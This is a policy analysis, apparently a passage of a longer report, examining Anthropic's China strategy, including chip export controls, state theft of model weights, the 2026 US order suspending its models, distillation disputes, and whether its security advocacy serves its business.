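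Brookings objected that the controls may be speeding up China's AI progress by forcing its engineers to be efficient, while costing American companies sales. A related worry is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Amodei partly conceded this at CFR, saying the controls might "have the impact of stimulating China". But he thought Huawei was about four years behind Nvidia and would need another ten to twenty years to catch up, by which time the decisive period would be over. He told ChinaTalk that this period would fall in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest.

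The dispute over controls is largely about when powerful AI will arrive. If Amodei is right about the dates, a stronger Chinese chip industry in the late 2030s is an acceptable result of the controls. If the decisive systems take until 2040, much of the controls' effect will have come too early, and China may have competitive chips by then.

He has not softened the policy since. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party and that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, according to Quartz. But he now expects less from the controls. In January 2025 he hoped they would ensure that only the United States and its allies had the most powerful systems. By July 2026 he claimed only that China could not build *more* powerful models than America's without American chips. He wrote that distillation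 could bring China to within a few months of the American frontier.

### What the lead is for

This change matters because Amodei wanted the lead to give the United States time for safety work. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were level, neither would have a reason to slow down, and that warnings about China overtaking were a correct argument against American safety laws. A country can lead by moving faster, which leaves less time for care, or by holding its rival back, and he preferred to do more of the latter. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

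A lead of a few months is too short for that. It also makes security more important, since a thief could erase the whole lead by copying the weights once. A lead is useful for safety only if companies use it. Amodei told CFR that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, and the company announced another delay in November 2026. But one company can't use a national lead on its own, so Amodei's plan needs a law that also binds Anthropic's American rivals, as he acknowledged.

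Critics also doubt that a race can be combined with cooperation. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with Amodei about export controls but did not think an "aggressively adversarial framing" would lead to good outcomes. Amodei has never ruled out cooperation. In 2025 he supported talks with China but doubted they would achieve much without compelling evidence of a shared danger. In July 2026 he went further and called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. He said this testing would have to be global and would need even the Chinese Communist Party "on board". He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons.

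He is therefore asking Beijing to accept inspection of its best models while asking Washington to deny China the chips to train them. The two requests are compatible if, as he hopes, a weaker China is more willing to bargain. But China may just as well decide that testing is another way to keep it behind. The evidence he cites doesn't settle which is more likely, and Mowshowitz's worry about tone seems reasonable even to someone who accepts the chip controls.

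### A state adversary and a standard that leaves states out

Amodei warns mainly about China, yet the ASL-3 standard does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, and since February 2026 the company has only recommended protection against them. Amodei has known for years that such protection is difficult. In a ChinaTalk interview, Jordan Schneider reminded him of his earlier remark that a state would succeed in stealing the weights if it made this its top priority. Amodei replied that protecting the most powerful models from theft by states for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible.

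Anthropic's argument that a model at the ASL-3 level adds little to what a state can already do is a partial defence of the exclusion. Export controls also limit what a thief can do with a stolen copy, because running millions of copies takes many chips. However, Amodei told Schneider that running a stolen model is "not that difficult", though using it to develop the next one is much harder. He also expects the systems that would matter most to a state to arrive about now, so the limits of the models can't justify the exclusion for long.

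His own answer is to get help from the American government and the models themselves. Better models can help find intruders, but they also help attackers. The government can help more, because its counterintelligence agencies can watch foreign services and warn a company about an operation or a recruited employee better than any private security team can. But these agencies can't do the work inside the company, so Anthropic would still have to isolate its storage, cut the number of people with access and accept slower research.

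Schneider doubted that the government could do this, given that Chinese hackers had accessed a commerce secretary's emails and American phone calls. He then moved on to another question, and Amodei did not address the point.

Anthropic's relations with Washington have since become difficult. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reported that the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026. On 12 June, three days after the public launch of Claude Fable 5, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. The order covered foreign nationals inside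 and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company switched both models off for every customer to ensure compliance.

The order was an export control, a tool Amodei had long recommended for chips, but it was apparently unrelated to stolen weights. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which it considered narrow and no reason to recall a model. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the government lifted the limits after a Commerce Department review. The order ended on 30 June, 18 days after it began, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

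The episode shows that Washington can restrict access to a model within hours, but not that it can keep a foreign intelligence service out of Anthropic's systems. That work is slower and depends on trust between the government and the company. They had already cooperated to some extent, since the government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. But the government lacks the tools to stop distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that current export controls do not cover it at scale, even as Anthropic was asking for the government's help against Alibaba.

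Government help could narrow the gap, but the gap remains more than a year after Amodei asked for that help at CFR. Anthropic still does not have to meet any standard for withstanding a determined operation by China, the adversary he considers most capable.

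## Whether the security argument serves Anthropic's business

Anthropic stands to gain from almost every security policy it supports, and it has told investors how theft and copying could hurt its business, but that doesn't show it supports these policies for profit. The evidence on motive is mixed. Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned customers at some cost, but decided to seek Gulf money when it needed capital. There is a case for chip controls that doesn't depend on Anthropic, but when it complains about distillation, it is defending its own product as well as the public.

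### Gain, motive and justification

Critics who accuse Anthropic of self-interest tend to combine three claims: that the company gains from a policy, that it supports the policy because of that gain, and that there is no other good reason to support it. Market prices and company filings can establish a gain. Motive is harder to establish, and the best evidence comes from private documents and from occasions when security cost the company money. A policy is justified if it works and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and people with no stake in Anthropic can judge that.

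A policy that raised Anthropic's value by 1% would be worth $15 billion to shareholders, based on the $1.5 trillion value that Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gave for the company when it went public in November. Anthropic (2026) announced that the company itself was selling about 956 million shares, for roughly $79 billion before fees.

Amodei says openly that he wants the United States to stay ahead of China, but he said in July 2026 that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal". In principle these are different aims. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and a policy that holds China back helps them as much as it helps Anthropic. But cheap Chinese models compete with all three, so a national lead is also worth money to them. Anthropic itself combined the two aims in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported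 regions* (2025), which objected that Chinese-owned companies could use its models to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the company has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its motives are therefore probably mixed, and finding a commercial one doesn't rule out the others.

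### What the critics say, and their own interests

Nvidia accused Anthropic of using the security argument to serve its business in May 2025, after Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and said that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". A month later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Nvidia had an obvious interest of its own, since it had just taken a $4.5 billion charge on chips that new export limits stopped it from selling to China.

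In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping public rules to benefit a private company. Sacks was defending an administration that opposed state AI laws, and he blamed Anthropic for rules he thought hurt start-ups. The dispute was still going in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei wrote a long defence of his approach to regulation that month, after an investor criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts.

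Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, joined the critics in November 2025, soon after Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code in attempted break-ins at about 30 organisations. LeCun said that people seeking regulatory capture were spreading "dubious studies so that open source models are regulated out of existence". Meta had built its AI strategy on publishing model weights.

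A year later, on the day Anthropic priced its shares, dozens of researchers and start-up founders signed an open letter called the MisAnthropic Statement. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic's record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety*, quoted the signatories' charge that the company had "lobbied for self-serving regulation" while weakening its safety pledges. Ma's article appeared in the state-run Global Times, and some of the founders may compete with Anthropic or build on open models.

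Having a stake in the dispute doesn't make either the critics or Anthropic wrong. The weakness in the critics' remarks is that they attribute a commercial motive to Anthropic, and their only evidence is that it stands to gain.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's own prospectus, first filed on 26 October 2026 and amended for the third time on 17 November, shows the gain. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic described its weights in the October version as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. It warned that distillation and other copying could make its products less distinctive and let competitors sell similar ones for less. In the same passage, it warned that copies could lack its safety controls and raise national security concerns, so the same copying could harm both its business and the public.

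Some outsiders think the commercial danger to Anthropic is already severe. Ma reported that the research firm New Constructs doubted that Anthropic had "a viable business" because of its operating losses and competition from open-source models.

Other parts of the prospectus are less consistent with the critics' account. Anthropic told investors that stricter AI regulation in the United States could let competitors in less regulated countries innovate and grow faster, yet it has been asking for stricter regulation. It also warned that the US government might further restrict whom it can serve. However, companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the prospectus shows that these interests exist but not how much they matter inside the company.

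Anthropic also treats commercial success as part of its safety mission. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) noted that the company presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. The reasoning is that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to influence how AI develops, which is expensive. This belief can be sincere, but it makes motive very hard to test, because almost any profitable decision can count as a decision for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was understating to investors both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

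### Chip controls and distillation

Export controls help Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors and by keeping Chinese buyers out of the market for chips that Anthropic needs in enormous numbers. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more computing.

The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, five months before Anthropic released Claude. Officials with no stake in the company therefore considered the policy justified before Anthropic had a product to protect. They may have been wrong, and the timing is still disputed, but that dispute is about whether controls work.

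Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, Amodei again argued publicly that the United States should not sell chips to the Chinese Communist Party. A company guided only by profit would probably have been more tactful with a major supplier and investor. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that Anthropic benefits from the policy. It gives little support to the claim that this benefit is the motive, and it counts against the idea that the policy has no other basis.

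The critics have a better case on distillation. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI models, even harmless ones, and a rule that broad exists to protect a product. Anthropic therefore probably has a commercial motive for fighting distillation as well as a public one. Its complaint still has merit, because the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But a law against all large-scale distillation would protect Anthropic's prices as well as the public, whereas a law aimed only at public safety would concentrate on copies with dangerous abilities.

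### The July 2026 dispute over open-weights models

The dispute began with Kimi K3, an open-weights model from Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) said the model approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation.

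On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weights models, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. PPC Land reported that the number of signatories soon reached 77. Google and OpenAI signed, leaving Anthropic the only frontier developer that had declined. Critics accused it of quietly lobbying for restrictions that would hold back its Chinese competitors.

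Amodei replied on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his two main fears, because neither the Chinese military nor a terrorist is a legitimate American business. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his motive.

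He refused to sign the letter because he disagreed with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine campaign takes years. He agreed with the signatories that targeted legal and commercial measures should address distillation.

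The critics have produced no public evidence that Anthropic lobbied for a ban, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya also read its proposals as narrower than a ban. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that Google and OpenAI depend on the same business of selling access to closed models. If that business explained Anthropic's position, they would probably share it. The comparison is imperfect because Google and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, also publish some open-weights models.

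Amodei's denial also doesn't rule out other policies that could limit the use of open models. He wants the government to deter distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Sanctions on Moonshot could make its models much harder for American companies to use, and the most capable open models might fail a safety test because nobody can monitor or recall them after release. Anthropic would gain from either outcome without asking for a ban. The dispute supports the claim that Anthropic would benefit, but the accusation that this is its motive remains unproved.

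### Revenue given up and money accepted

Anthropic most clearly gave up business on 4 September 2025, when it barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it doesn't serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. The Decoder reported that it also covers customers who use Claude through cloud services, and that an Anthropic executive accepted losing some of the business to competitors.

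Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic had just announced annualised revenue of over $5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the executive meant $100 million to $300 million a year, the loss would be about 2% to 6% of revenue. Anthropic gave no figure in its own announcement, and no outsider appears to have checked the executive's. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer specialising in AI, did tell AFP that the immediate effect "may be modest", because American AI providers already faced barriers in China and Chinese groups were choosing local models (Daily Tribune, 2025).

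Even a modest loss is evidence against a purely commercial motive, but it is weaker evidence because some of the excluded customers might have copied Anthropic's product. By turning them away, Anthropic gave up sales now to protect its product later.

Amodei made the opposite choice about the Gulf. He told staff in a memo, which Wired published in July 2025, that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich authoritarian rulers. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The region had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He still opposed building large AI data centres there, because he thought control of the computing would give those governments more dangerous power than a financial stake would.

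That distinction is reasonable, and the memo doesn't concern weight theft or China. But it is the best private evidence of how Amodei weighs his principles against competition, and it shows him choosing to compromise them rather than fall behind. Anthropic also cited competition in February 2026, when it turned protection against state theft into a recommendation. The pattern suggests that the company will make sacrifices for its principles until its place at the frontier is at risk.

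Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon shows that restricting how its models are used can still cost it a lot of business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

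Anthropic's warnings about danger may also have hurt its business. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported a Financial Times count in which words about risk, regulation or restrictions made up 5 in every 1,000 words Anthropic published that year, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Critics said this talk had helped bring about the June order that forced the company to switch off its best models. If it did, that is some reason to doubt that the warnings were only a sales technique, although sales techniques sometimes backfire.

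### What Anthropic asks of government

In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for regulating advanced AI (Anthropic, 2026). Its duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The table lists some of these duties and their likely effects on Anthropic.

| Proposed duty | What Anthropic would bear | How Anthropic might gain |
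|---|---|---|
| Run a security programme against outsiders and insiders, with details to the government on request | Officials could examine defences that it now describes only in outline | Competitors with weaker security would have to spend more |
| Report theft of model weights within 15 days | It could not keep a known theft from the government | It would learn little directly, since reports go to officials |
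| Publish risk reports and let an independent evaluator see the full text | Outsiders could publish their disagreements | It already issues such reports, so competitors may have more to change |
| Share information about distillation attacks | It would have to reveal how it detects them | The government and other developers would help to defend its models |
| Face fines that grow with revenue, and possibly a block on new models | A regulator could stop a profitable release | The same rule would bind its competitors |

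The thresholds undercut Sacks's complaint about start-ups, at least for this proposal, because they would exempt small companies. They would still cover Anthropic, whose revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws without a strict federal law to replace them, whereas a company trying to escape regulation would usually prefer one weak national rule.

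A more plausible version of the charge is that Anthropic wants to make its own practices mandatory, which would cost its large competitors more than it costs Anthropic. The reporting rules probably would have that effect. The fines and the power to block models are less likely to, because they could hurt Anthropic as badly as anyone. The framework therefore supports the claim that Anthropic gains from some of its proposals, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic made them for that reason.

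Commercial caution may show more in what Anthropic left out of its proposal, which was a required level of protection against states. It named sophisticated state actors as a threat to model weights, yet it proposed only that security be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". When it loosened its own policy, it argued that one company can't bear the costs of such protection while its competitors don't. A law that required RAND's SL4 of every large developer would largely solve that problem, at least among American companies. Anthropic may have thought SL4 was still too difficult to require, or that a regulator should set the level. Still, Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry and would find it expensive to meet.
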